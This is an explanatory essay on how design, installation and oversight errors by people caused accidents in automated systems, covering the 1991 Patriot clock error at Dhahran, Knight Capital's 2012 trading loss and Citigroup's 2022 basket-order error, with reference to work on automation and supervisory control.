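# How human design and oversight errors cause accidents in automated missile defence and trading

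## Who does what in automated air defence and automated trading

Automated air-defence systems use radar and computers to find aircraft and missiles, identify which are threats and launch interceptors against them. Automated trading systems buy and sell shares and other securities according to rules that people wrote beforehand. Both act in seconds or fractions of a second. A person usually makes some of the decisions or can intervene, which makes these systems semi-automated. Both kinds are common. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, counted at least 30 countries with defensive weapons that can fire without waiting for a person's approval. Large investors routinely use programs to split up their orders.

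When an automated air defence system kills the wrong people or an automated trading system loses a firm's capital, many people's decisions can contribute. Engineers write the rules, technicians install them, and commanders and managers decide how much training operators get and who hears about earlier warnings. The operator at the console or trading desk acts last, and so is the obvious person to examine first. To work out each person's share of responsibility, we need to know who does what when the system works normally.

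### A Patriot engagement

The Patriot, in service since 1984, is a U.S. Army system designed to shoot down aircraft, cruise missiles and shorter-range ballistic missiles. A battery, the unit that fires the missiles, has a radar, launchers and an engagement control station for the crew. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two levels above the battery: a battalion headquarters that coordinates several batteries, and an Air Force authority that gives permission to engage. John Hawley is a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began working on the Patriot in the late 1970s, and his account sharply criticises the Army, his employer.

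An engagement begins when the radar detects an object and the computer opens a track, a running record of the object's position, speed and identity. The computer then classifies the object, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. Identification means determining whose it is. The standard tool is identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer in code. The crew can leave identification to the computer or do it by hand, and can add information that radar can't supply, such as word from headquarters that a friendly flight is due.

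The next step is the decision to shoot. According to *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, the Army's 1997 field manual, the software evaluates every track, identifies those that are hostile and threatening, ranks them in the order the battery should engage them, and shows the operators the result. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can override any automatic engagement decision and, in Hawley's outline of the cycle, can also abort the missile in flight.

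*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces a ten-step scale of automation by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, which runs from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the operator. Semi-automatic mode matches the fifth step, where the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. Automatic mode matches the sixth, where the operator has a limited time to veto the suggestion. The steps are adjacent, but an operator's uncertainty, distraction or slowness has opposite effects in the two modes. It may let a real missile through in semi-automatic mode, whereas in automatic mode it lets the battery fire at whatever the computer has misclassified.

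The Army has a serious reason for accepting that danger. Hawley thinks ballistic missiles arrive too fast, and intercepting them is too intricate, for people to take part directly in each step. His early studies found the automatic mode unsuitable against ordinary aircraft; engineers had adapted its logic from an older system meant for nuclear war. He also objects that the mode is nearly all-or-none, with few "decision leverage points" at which a crew can steer an engagement already under way. The right to override is therefore useful only to the extent that the crew have the time and information to use it.

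### A large share order

Suppose a fund manager wants to sell 390,000 shares of one company. Offering them all at once would push the price down, so the firm spreads the sale out. *Trading Algorithms* (Beason and Wahal, 2020) describes the first steps. The firm's order system combines the orders of several funds into one block, which goes through a compliance stage to a second system for execution. The block then goes to one or more brokers, each of which offers one or more execution algorithms. These programs split a large order into small ones and send them to market according to a set rule.

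The trader picks an algorithm and sets it. For example, to spread an order for 390,000 shares evenly over the 390-minute New York trading day, she would set a pace of 1,000 shares a minute. Her broker may also help with the settings. In *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Rule 606 of Regulation NMS*, the staff of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission treat a broker as exercising discretion whenever it helps to adjust parameters that could affect how, when or where an order goes. The trader's firm and the broker can therefore share responsibility for the same settings.

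Programs carry out the remaining steps. The algorithm sets each small order's price, expiry time and visibility to other traders. A pre-trade control checks the order against limits the firm has chosen, for example on size or price, and can block it. The order router, the software that sends orders out and records what has been filled, passes the order to a trading venue. The venue can be an exchange, an alternative trading system or a market maker who deals off the exchange, according to an SEC staff report on market conditions in early 2021. Once the venue has matched the order with a buyer, it reports the fill, and the algorithm subtracts those shares from the number left to sell.

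The trader approves the large order but not each small one. She watches the large order's progress and can slow it down, cancel the rest or use a kill switch, which stops a program's or a whole firm's trading at once. Her role is more like that of a Patriot crew in automatic mode than in semi-automatic mode.

If she mistakenly types 39 minutes instead of 390, the program sells 10,000 shares a minute, even though every component works as its makers intended. A pre-trade control that blocks any single order above 5,000 shares does not help if the algorithm sends ten orders of 1,000 each. Somebody would have had to think to set a limit on the total per minute. Brokers can also be lax about such limits for their clients. *Equity Trading in the 21st Century*, a paper commissioned by the brokerage Knight Capital, warned of thinly capitalised brokers who let electronic traders into the market under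 the broker's name with insufficient real-time controls, and supported an SEC proposal for a rule on the matter.

### What automation leaves to people

Engineers call the job of the trader, and of the Patriot crew in automatic mode, supervisory control. A machine runs the process while a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes, as a driver using cruise control sets the speed, watches the road and brakes when necessary. People who write about weapons often call such a person "on the loop" and someone who must approve each action "in the loop".

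A latent fault is a defect in design, software or organisation that does no harm until particular conditions arise. Scharre gives the example of eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computers all shut down when the aircraft crossed the international date line on their first Pacific deployment. The date line was well known, but the tests had not revealed what the software would do there.

A rule or program is brittle when it fails in situations its designers did not plan for. For example, an office light with a motion sensor turns off while someone sits still reading, because its designer used movement to detect people. Automation bias, which psychologists have measured in experiments, is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. A driver shows this bias when he follows his navigation device past a "road closed" sign.

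In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, examined why people make poor supervisors of automation in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. She argued that designers who think operators are unreliable try to remove them from the system, but designers make errors too, and those errors can be a major source of trouble in operation. Operators are left with whatever tasks the designers cannot work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that includes the rare and hard cases.

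The job left to operators also deprives them of the practice it requires. Manual skill fades without use, so experienced operators who have spent a long time monitoring an automated plant may be inexperienced by the time they have to take over. They learn how the process behaves only by acting on it and seeing the result. They also lack a feel for its current state. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get that feel, which someone who has to take over in a hurry cannot do. These gaps matter most at take-over, when something is probably wrong with the process and operators need more skill than usual.

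Bainbridge, citing vigilance experiments, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. She also called monitoring a computer's decisions "an impossible task", even for someone who stays attentive. The owners installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the person cannot check its decisions as they come. He can only judge whether they look acceptable, and if the owners automated the process because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear how much weight his opinion should have.

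She proposed modest remedies. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short part of each shift or practise on simulators, although no one can simulate an unknown fault. Automatic systems should fail obviously, since a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until it is too late to control. She thought a process that can fail within a few seconds needs a dependable automatic response rather than a human one. If engineers cannot supply that response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. She added that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person, may require the most spending on operator training.

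Hawley and colleagues make much the same argument about air defence, which they treat as another kind of process control. An Army general later described the difficulty to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

Bainbridge based her argument on laboratory and plant studies and had no count of accidents. She remarked that people who had collected data on designers' errors were reluctant to publish them. The argument also does not show that automation does more harm than good. A machine that fails badly once in ten years may still be safer than a skilled crew that errs every month, and Scharre accepts that automated systems may well outperform people under normal conditions. The argument is more useful for predicting what form failures will take. Hawley says something similar about his whole discipline: its specialists are very good at forecasting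 the kinds of errors people will make with a given system, but very weak at forecasting when and how often they will make them.

### Why compare missiles with markets

Scharre's report was an early attempt to compare the two fields. He was writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, about future weapons that would choose their own targets, and trading was one of several analogies, along with nuclear plants and spacecraft. He singled out trading because it alone among them involves opponents, as air defence does. Everyone who works at a nuclear plant, by contrast, wants it to run safely. Competitors conceal their programs, so nobody can test in advance how the programs will interact, and an opponent who can predict a program's behaviour can exploit it. Air defence and trading also both happen fast and leave people mostly supervising, so they are similar enough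 for the comparison to be useful.

Scharre's measure of risk also brings out where the likeness stops. He calls the harm that a failing system can do before a person corrects it its "damage potential", which grows with the hazard of the task, the speed of operation and the delay before correction. As a rough sum:

damage ≈ harm per action × actions per minute × minutes until someone stops it

If selling in haste loses ten cents a share, the mistyped sale of 10,000 shares a minute loses $1,000 in one minute and $10,000 in ten, so a trader who reacts quickly saves most of the money. Exchanges can also sometimes cancel plainly mistaken trades, and they have circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when prices move too far too fast. A missile, by contrast, does all its harm with a single action. The crew have only the seconds of its flight to abort it, and after that a quick reaction can only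 prevent the next launch. Scharre points out that war also has no arbiter to call a "time out".

He does find something like a circuit breaker in air defence. The operator must approve each shot, so one failure does not lead to many. This protection is strongest in semi-automatic mode, and it depends on the operator really checking.

Traders also get more practice, in Bainbridge's sense of regularly using a skill, than Patriot crews do. A trader sends real orders every working day and soon sees how they turned out, while a Patriot crew may serve for years without facing a hostile missile. Lost skill is therefore likely to matter more in air defence, and errors in settings and software are likely to matter more in trading, where people change both often.

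### Four kinds of human error

Design errors are mistakes in deciding what the system does, such as which features of a track count as signs of a missile, which limits a pre-trade control enforces, or what happens when the operator does nothing. They can remain latent for years. The designer's decision may have been sensible for the conditions he expected, and the error may have been made by whoever later used the system under different ones.

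Technicians install and maintain the systems. Even when the design is sound, they can cause accidents by loading the wrong version of a program, leaving a test setting in place or putting off a repair. Scharre notes that identical systems share their flaws, whereas thousands of people are very unlikely to make precisely the same mistake at once. One careless update can therefore make many systems fail in the same way at the same time, which no single careless operator could do.

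When operators misjudge how far to trust the machine, they usually trust it too much. In air defence, this automation bias can lead to friendly fire, a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces. Trusting the machine too little also causes harm. Hawley describes crews who control the system so tightly during a mass missile attack that it cannot keep up with the threat.

Commanders, managers and regulators make the errors in organisation and oversight when they decide on training, staffing, rules and how to handle warnings. These errors often explain why an operator trusts the machine when he should not, since someone taught him to trust it or gave him no time to learn when not to. Hawley argues that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, even if the regulations require human control.

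## The clock error that disabled a Patriot battery in 1991

On the evening of 25 February 1991, in the last week of the Gulf War, Iraq fired a Scud, a Soviet-designed ballistic missile, at the Saudi city of Dhahran. Its warhead hit a warehouse in the suburb of Al Khobar that the U.S. Army was using as a barracks. The explosion and fire killed 28 American soldiers and injured about 100. According to the Department of Defense's *Iraq's Use of Scuds During Operation Desert Storm*, the strike caused more combat casualties than any other single incident of the war. Two Patriot batteries had the Scud in range. One was out of service, and the other, Alpha Battery, was operating but never fired.

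Officers first blamed the Scud. At one press briefing they cited the path of debris from a missile that was breaking up, and a senior officer told reporters that the missile had started tumbling, which put it outside the limits for an engagement. In June 1991 a retired officer from the Patriot project said instead that the Scud had flown faster than the program allowed for. *Patriot info* (Orr, 1991) summarises this account from the magazine Aviation Week.

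The account that has lasted comes from *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates the government for Congress. GAO investigators interviewed staff at the Patriot Project Office, the Army office in Alabama that maintained the software, and checked the Army's findings against the program's code. They concluded that Alpha Battery's computer had been running for over 100 hours without a restart. Over that time, an error in how it calculated time had grown until the radar was searching the wrong part of the sky.

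Nobody can prove outright that the clock error caused the failure, because the battery recorded no data. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991) describes internal papers in which Army investigators called a software fault the most likely explanation but wrote that the exact reason would never be known for sure. Still, the fault would have stopped any battery that had been running for so long from tracking a Scud, so little doubt remains.

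### The range gate and the clock

A Patriot radar first searches its whole beam. When it detects an object with the characteristics of a Scud, the computer predicts where the object should be at the next look and marks out an area around that position, called the range gate. It then processes only echoes from inside the gate. A second echo there confirms the Scud, and tracking continues. If the gate is empty, the computer treats the first detection as a false alarm.

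To make the prediction, the computer multiplies the target's speed by the time since the last detection. So for a target flying at 2,000 metres a second, a timing error of a tenth of a second moves the gate by 200 metres.

The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second, in whole numbers, from the moment the crew switched the computer on. To get seconds, the program multiplied the count by one tenth. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals: it runs 0.000110011001100… for ever. The computer's registers, the small stores in which it does arithmetic, held only 24 bits, so the program used a value cut off to fit. Arnold (2000), in *The Patriot Missile Failure*, worked through the result. The stored tenth was too small by about 0.000000095, so the computed time fell behind by that many seconds at every tick. In 100 hours the clock ticks 100 × 60 × 60 × 10 =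 3,600,000 times:

0.000000095 × 3,600,000 ≈ 0.34 seconds

GAO tabulated how far the error moves the gate. The last column below shows the same calculation using the Scud speed given in GAO's text, 3,750 miles an hour (about 1,676 metres a second).

| Hours since start-up | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in GAO's table (metres) | Shift at 1,676 m/s (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 46 |
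| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 115 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 575 |

GAO does not explain the difference. Dividing the distances in its table by the clock errors gives about 2,000 metres a second, so its staff evidently used a higher speed in the table than in the text. Both speeds are plausible. GAO's text puts a Scud's speed at Mach 5, or five times the speed of sound. *The Patriot Air Defense System*, an appendix to an Army history of the war, puts its final speed at Mach 6, which is about 2,000 metres a second at GAO's conversion rate.

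The choice of speed does not change the outcome. Project Office staff told GAO that a Patriot will not track a Scud once the gate has shifted by 50 per cent or more, which corresponds to 137 metres in the table. At either speed, Alpha Battery's gate had shifted by more than four times that distance.

Better rounding would not have saved the battery either. *Floating-Point Arithmetic & the Patriot Missile Failure* (2023) works through a textbook exercise in which the tenth is rounded to the nearest value instead of cut off, which reduces the error to a quarter of its size. The gate would still have been 171 metres out after 100 hours, and the system would have lost its targets after about 80 hours rather than 20.

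### A correction in only some places

This arithmetic does not by itself explain the failure. To follow a missile, the program needed the time between two radar pulses, not the time since start-up. If both readings were slow by the same third of a second, subtracting one from the other would cancel the error. The computer scientist Robert Skeel pointed out in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992) that the interval should have been wrong by only 0.0001 per cent.

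Skeel learned that the software was about 20 years old and that programmers had modified it several times to cope with fast ballistic missiles. One modification added a subroutine that converted clock time more accurately. The program needed the subroutine in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them. As a result, the program could subtract a time converted the old way, which ran slow, from an accurate time converted the new way.

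Suppose two pulses come exactly one second apart, 100 hours after start-up. The true times are 360,000 and 360,001 seconds.

Old conversion for both: 360,000.6567 − 359,999.6567 = 1.0000 seconds

New conversion for the second pulse only: 360,001.0000 − 359,999.6567 = 1.3433 seconds

The first answer is wrong by about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels two millimetres. The second answer includes a third of a second of flight that has not taken place, and the gate ends up 687 metres too far along the missile's path. The more accurate subroutine therefore made the tracking much worse. The programmers could have avoided the error by inserting it everywhere or by leaving the crude conversion alone. (Knight Capital's trading loss in 2012 also followed a partial installation of new code.)

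Skeel's account is more complete than GAO's because it explains why the errors failed to cancel, although he does not name his informants and GAO does not mention the subroutine. *Deadly Round-Off Error* (Saǧlam, 2016) describes the incomplete insertion as a failed attempt to fix the drift in the range gate. The dates make that unlikely. The Project Office learned of the drift from batteries already in the field, so the mixed conversions were probably in service before anyone tried to correct the drift.

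Ladkin (2015), in *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure*, criticises a more basic design choice, the use of time since start-up for tracking. Following a question from his colleague Martyn Thomas, he asks why the program didn't use the time since the current radar scan began. That count would be so short that even an inaccurately stored value of 0.1 would do no harm. The criticism also holds on Skeel's account, because the old and new conversions would then have given almost identical readings.

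### What the Army knew and told its crews

The Patriot's designers expected it to fight in Europe, against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to Mach 2. Batteries would move often to avoid detection and operate for only a few hours in one place. Under those conditions the fault would have caused no failure, because after eight hours the clock error moves the gate by only about 18 metres for a target at Mach 2. In Saudi Arabia the Army put batteries in fixed positions, ran some for days and used them against missiles more than twice as fast.

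American commanders also had little data on how the system was performing. The Patriot had no built-in recorder, and the commanders refused to attach portable ones because they feared this would shut the system down. Saǧlam traces the fear to a malfunction that appeared just after someone plugged in a recorder. Israeli commanders did use recorders, and on 11 February the Project Office received Israeli data showing a 20 per cent shift in the range gate after eight hours of continuous running.

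The shift grows in proportion to time, so anyone who knew that the system would fail at a 50 per cent shift could work out from the 20 per cent shift after 8 hours that it would fail after 20 hours. GAO published this calculation a year later. Army officials did not use the data that way in February. They thought the Israeli experience was not typical and assumed that other crews ran their systems for less than eight hours at a time.

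Army officials corrected the program and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February the Project Office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, and said a software change was coming. The office did not specify how many hours were too long, because officials presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose its targets. GAO does not report any advice to restart the computer, which takes 60 to 90 seconds and resets the clock to zero.

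The papers that The Seattle Times described conflict with GAO on whether an alert was sent. The newspaper reported that technicians considered the problem minor and sent none. GAO's version is probably right, because GAO investigated for longer and gives the message's date and content. In both versions, the crews never received a limit they could follow.

If Alpha Battery had been running for about 100 hours, its crew had last restarted the computer around 21 February, the day of the warning. The battery would have passed the 20-hour limit the next day and been unable to track a Scud for about three days before the attack. Iraq aimed only two Scuds at Dhahran in that time, both on 23 February, and neither exposed the fault. According to the Department of Defense, one was on a harmless course and the other broke up in flight.

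The corrected software had to be delivered on tape. Saǧlam, citing Aviation Week, reports that the tapes left the United States on 23 February and reached Riyadh the next day, but that the Army had not given them top delivery priority. They arrived in Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Army officials attributed the delay to the time needed to arrange wartime transport.

On the night of the attack, Alpha Battery's crew could do nothing to compensate. Orr relates that they received warnings of the Scud by voice and data link, but their display showed no target to engage. Major Larry Hollars, who commanded the battalion, watched on a monitor in his bunker as the missile came within about 20 miles of the air base, and could see that Alpha's radar was not tracking it. *The Patriot Air Defense System* records that many Patriot crews had by then switched to launching by hand. This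 let them choose what to shoot at, but only from the targets the computer showed them. In Patriot's friendly-fire accidents of 2003, the computer did show the crews a target, but classified it wrongly.

### The coding fault and the missing limit

Converting the clock time consistently or restarting the system soon enough would have kept the range gate on the Scud. In *Patriot Missile Software Problem*, Hefley (1992) of the Software Engineering Institute argued that people who looked only at the code were missing the main point. He thought the Project Office had failed to understand how crews used the system in the field and had not given them forceful guidance. Neither failure depended on the programming language or the hardware.

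He is right about the last two weeks before the attack. The programmers' mistake is easy to understand. They were changing old code in a hurry, and Saǧlam quotes Colonel David Heebner, who commanded the American Patriot crews in Israel, as saying that wartime changes took two weeks where they would normally take two years. A test lasting a few hours would also have shown only a small shift. But the Project Office had known of the drift for two weeks by the time of the attack. It had the data to calculate a limit on running time and had already written to the users. Restarting every eight hours would have kept the shift to about 55 metres, and the office could have added that instruction to its message without flying a tape to Saudi Arabia.

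Restarting the computer carried a risk, because a missile might have arrived while it was starting up. A Scud was in the air for only about seven minutes, and the satellite warning left a crew a minute or two to act. But a 90-second restart every eight hours would have taken about 0.3 per cent of the time, and Saǧlam suggests that neighbouring batteries could have taken turns. Lieutenant General Ellis Parker, the Army Staff director, conceded in a June 1991 memo that a restart would have "decreased the chance" of the error.

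The designers may be partly to blame for the missing limit. Ladkin notes that GAO does not establish whether the Patriot's requirements ever stated a maximum running time. If they did not, the "few hours" in the original plan was only an expectation about how long crews would run the system. In that case, the crews in Saudi Arabia broke no rule by leaving the computer on. The warning of 21 February also gave them little reason to think it applied to them.

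### Whether a working battery would have stopped the Scud

Alpha Battery might have missed the Scud even if it had tracked it. The Army at first claimed that Patriots had succeeded against more than 80 per cent of Scuds in Saudi Arabia and 50 per cent in Israel. Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?* reported that the Army later cut these figures to 70 and 40 per cent. In the same article, Steven Hildreth, a defence specialist at the Congressional Research Service, said that the Army's 1991 data supported a claim of only "one warhead kill".

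GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence of a destroyed target in about 9 per cent of engagements and weaker evidence in another 16 per cent. The Army had collected too little performance data for anyone to say precisely how often the Patriot succeeded, so these figures are not hit rates.

Theodore Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to fill the gap with television footage and concluded that the Patriots had destroyed no Scud warheads. GAO's *Postal's Video Analysis*, which misspells his name, rejected the footage as a basis for counting hits or misses. A later review, *Technical debate over Patriot performance in the Gulf War* (1999), found the technical objections to the video evidence "largely wanting" and the Army's scores flatly contradicted by those from the videos.

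The clock error probably caused 28 deaths if the Army's revised figure for Saudi Arabia is right, but on Postol's account the warhead would probably have come down even if Alpha Battery had fired.

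## Software changes and warnings that went unchecked at Knight Capital and Citigroup

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Its order router kept buying and selling shares to fill customer orders it had already filled. Staff had put new code in most of the places that needed it but missed one, as with the Patriot's clock conversion.

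The main evidence is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled its case against the firm. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them.

### Old code and a reused flag

Knight's router, SMARS, handled each customer order, the "parent", by sending out one or more smaller "child" orders until it had bought or sold the full amount. One function that did this was Power Peg. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where an order could still start it.

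Power Peg depended on a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the code once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight's programmers moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's program because they wanted it for another application. After that, Power Peg could no longer detect when an order was complete. Nobody retested it, presumably because nobody used it, and the latent fault remained for seven years.

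In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was about to start a programme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote new router code so that its customers could take part. Each eligible order carried a flag, a yes-or-no marker that determined which code the router ran. The programmers reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg, intending to delete Power Peg at the same time. The flag started the new function on servers with the new code, but it started Power Peg on any server that still had the old code. If the programmers had created a new flag, a server with the old code would probably have ignored it, and a missed installation would have done much less harm.

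Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required one to. The router group, unlike other groups at Knight, had no written procedures for installing code.

### The morning of 1 August 2012

At 8:01 a.m. an internal system began emailing a group of Knight employees. The emails referred to SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Orders meant for trading before the market opened triggered these emails, not the orders that later caused the loss. The system had sent 97 emails by the time the market opened at 9:30.

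Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The wording might also have reassured anyone who read them, since it suggested the old function was off. But Knight had stopped using Power Peg nine years earlier, so anyone who knew the router's history could have asked why that function was producing errors.

When the market opened, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth server, flagged orders started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders in rapid succession regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router.

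Senior staff noticed the growing positions almost at once but could not quickly tell where they came from. Knight had no procedure for such an incident and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so its technology staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading.

In one attempt at a repair, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, a common response when software fails just after an update. This made things worse because incoming orders still carried the flag, which now triggered the old Power Peg code on those servers too. The SEC does not say when this happened or how much of the loss followed it.

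The defective code turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving over 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted stock in 80 companies, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of stock it did not own in 74 others. Its trading also moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading volume while the price moved by over 10 per cent.

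### A monitor that could not stop orders

Senior staff saw the positions in a tool called PMON, which displayed trades after they had taken place and had no connection to the software that sent orders. It gave no automatic alerts and did not show each account's limits, so a viewer had to know a limit to recognise that Knight had passed it. When trading was heavy, PMON's reports were late and inaccurate.

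Most of the positions ended up in an account that Knight used for trades its systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it. Knight knew how to build such a control, because one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they breached their profit-and-loss limits.

Most of Knight's pre-trade controls checked orders before they reached the router, so they could not catch an error that began inside it. One control on the router kept an order's price within 9.5 per cent of the best market price, but it did not cover orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, which included all 212 orders. The SEC pointed out that Knight lacked a simpler check, which would have compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it.

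### What an automatic limit would have saved

Scharre's measure of damage, applied to Knight's figures, gives about $115 lost per trade and 89,000 trades a minute:

$115 × 89,000 × 45 ≈ $460 million

That is about $10.2 million a minute. Even if a well-organised team had found the right switch in five minutes, the firm would have lost about $50 million.

An estimate of what an automatic position limit would have saved starts with Knight's gross position of $6.65 billion, the sum of its unwanted purchases and sales. The estimate assumes that this position grew steadily for 45 minutes, that Knight lost the same share of every dollar in it (about 7 cents), and that the limit would have stopped all further orders at once.

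| Automatic limit on gross position | Time to reach it | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million, the account's existing limit | 0.8 seconds | $140,000 |
| $200 million | 81 seconds | $14 million |
| $1 billion | 6.8 minutes | $69 million |
| None | – | $460 million |

The real position probably grew unevenly, and faster once Power Peg was running on more servers. A limit that relied on PMON's delayed figures would also have acted late, and each minute of delay would have cost about $10 million. Knight might not have wanted to enforce the $2 million limit automatically, since the account held several kinds of position and exceeding the limit briefly and harmlessly could have halted normal business. But even a $200 million limit would have prevented about 97 per cent of the loss.

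### Reviews that missed the router

Knight had already had a similar but smaller accident. In October 2011, after a weekend disaster recovery test, one trading desk kept using the test data to quote prices on Monday. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Managers changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but they did not consider more broadly whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

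In their 2011 review, Knight's compliance staff mostly listed the controls the firm had and confirmed that each one worked. That kind of review cannot find a missing control, and this one did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

The SEC fined Knight $12 million, less than 3 per cent of its losses from the accident, and made it hire an independent consultant to review its software and controls. The case was the SEC's first enforcement action under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of the orders they send to market (SEC, 2013).

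People still disagree about who at Knight was to blame. The SEC mainly blamed the missing procedures and said that a "simple double-check" of the installation could have prevented the accident.

### Fifty-eight million in the wrong field

Citigroup's accident of 2 May 2022 began with a typing error. Two British regulators investigated it and settled with Citigroup: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of large financial firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) is the better source on the morning of the accident, and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) is better on the four years before it.

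A client had asked Citigroup's London arm to sell futures on a global share index. To offset part of the risk, a trader planned to sell $58 million of European shares as a basket, a group of orders placed together. The spreadsheet tool that could have built the basket was unavailable, so the trader entered it directly in the order management system.

That system accepted the size of a basket either as a dollar value or as a number of units of an index. The trader typed 58 million in the field for units. Each unit was worth $7,684.40:

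58,000,000 × $7,684.40 ≈ $446 billion

The regulators put the basket at $444 billion, made up of orders in 349 stocks across 13 countries.

The trader did check the size. One field on the screen multiplied the number of units by the index price, and it would normally have shown the true value. But the data feed that supplied the price was down, and the program used −1 in its place:

58,000,000 × (−1) = −58,000,000

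The trader expected to see 58 million, saw it and carried on. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader looked only at this one. Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail in an obvious way applies here. An empty field would have shown the trader that the check had not worked, but because of the −1, the typing error itself produced the figure the trader expected.

### What the warnings and blocks did

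At 8:56 a.m. London time, a box opened on the trader's screen listing 711 warnings, with only the first 18 lines visible without scrolling. The list mixed 65 hard blocks, which traders could not override, with 646 soft blocks, which they could. The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft blocks with one click, and chose to override them without scrolling down. Reading the whole list at two seconds a line would have taken nearly 24 minutes.

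The warning about the basket as a whole, which had a soft limit of $100 million, should have been the most useful. It was at the bottom of the list, according to the PRA, and it gave no total because it too relied on the missing market data.

A second box then asked the trader for final confirmation. It showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, roughly 3,400 times the intended sale, and the trader clicked "OK". The FCA does not say why the trader missed the figure. The length of the first list cannot explain it, but people who confirm orders all day may well stop reading the confirmation.

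The automatic controls did better, as the FCA's figures show:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected on entry to the algorithm system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Shares actually sold | parts of 283 orders | $1.4 billion |

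The hard blocks applied to each stock separately and stopped any order above $2 billion or 200 million shares, so an order for $1.9 billion of one company's shares could pass. The remaining $189 billion went to an execution algorithm that spreads sales over the day in line with usual trading volume. This slow pace probably limited the loss more than any single block did, since less than 1 per cent had been sold when the trader cancelled the order 14 minutes later.

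A hard block on total value would have stopped the entire basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since May 2013, with a limit of $4 billion by the time of the accident, but the firm never extended it to Europe. The regulators do not explain why. Another hard block stopped any order larger than 95 per cent of a stock's average daily volume, but it covered only orders sent straight to exchanges, not those sent through the algorithms. The FCA found that this block would also have stopped the whole basket if it had covered algorithmic orders.

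The algorithm system also suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far from its level when the order arrived. Staff had raised this threshold from 5 to 15 per cent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed it for two years. On the day, the system suspended eight orders.

### The fall in European shares

An index of continental European shares fell by just over 4 per cent within five minutes. The Nordic markets fell further, by about 6.5 per cent in Denmark, 7 per cent in Finland and 8 per cent in Sweden, according to Nasdaq Stockholm (2024), which said that prices returned to roughly their earlier levels after about seven minutes. Mellor (2022), in *One Citi trader’s bungled inputting error sparked a flash crash*, reported falls of over 5 per cent in Belgium and around 3 per cent in the Netherlands.

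The FCA and PRA say only that the falls "coincided" with Citigroup's sales. Nasdaq Stockholm's analysis identified a Citigroup company as the major seller. But $1.4 billion of sales looks small beside the €300 billion that the fall briefly took off share values, according to Bloomberg's *Citi’s Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades*. An investment manager quoted there blamed other firms' algorithms and automatic sell orders for most of the damage. Citigroup lost $48 million, about $3.5 million for each minute the order was live.

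### Two teams that did not catch the error

Citigroup had two teams that should have noticed the order. The team responsible for watching the firm's own algorithmic trades was on leave that morning. It was also short of staff, with one post vacant for a year. At 8:48, eight minutes before the order went out, it handed over to a desk that normally looked after clients' orders.

Within six seconds of the order's arrival, the covering desk's monitoring tool produced 284 alerts, one for each order above $25 million, and showed that they all came from the same trader. Nobody on the desk passed the alerts on. As prices fell, the desk answered clients' questions about the market, rang other trading desks and searched the newswires for the cause, which was the trading shown in the alerts.

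The other team watched for disorderly markets across the firm. Its software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, which hid most of the value involved. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. Nobody replied, and the team followed up four hours later.

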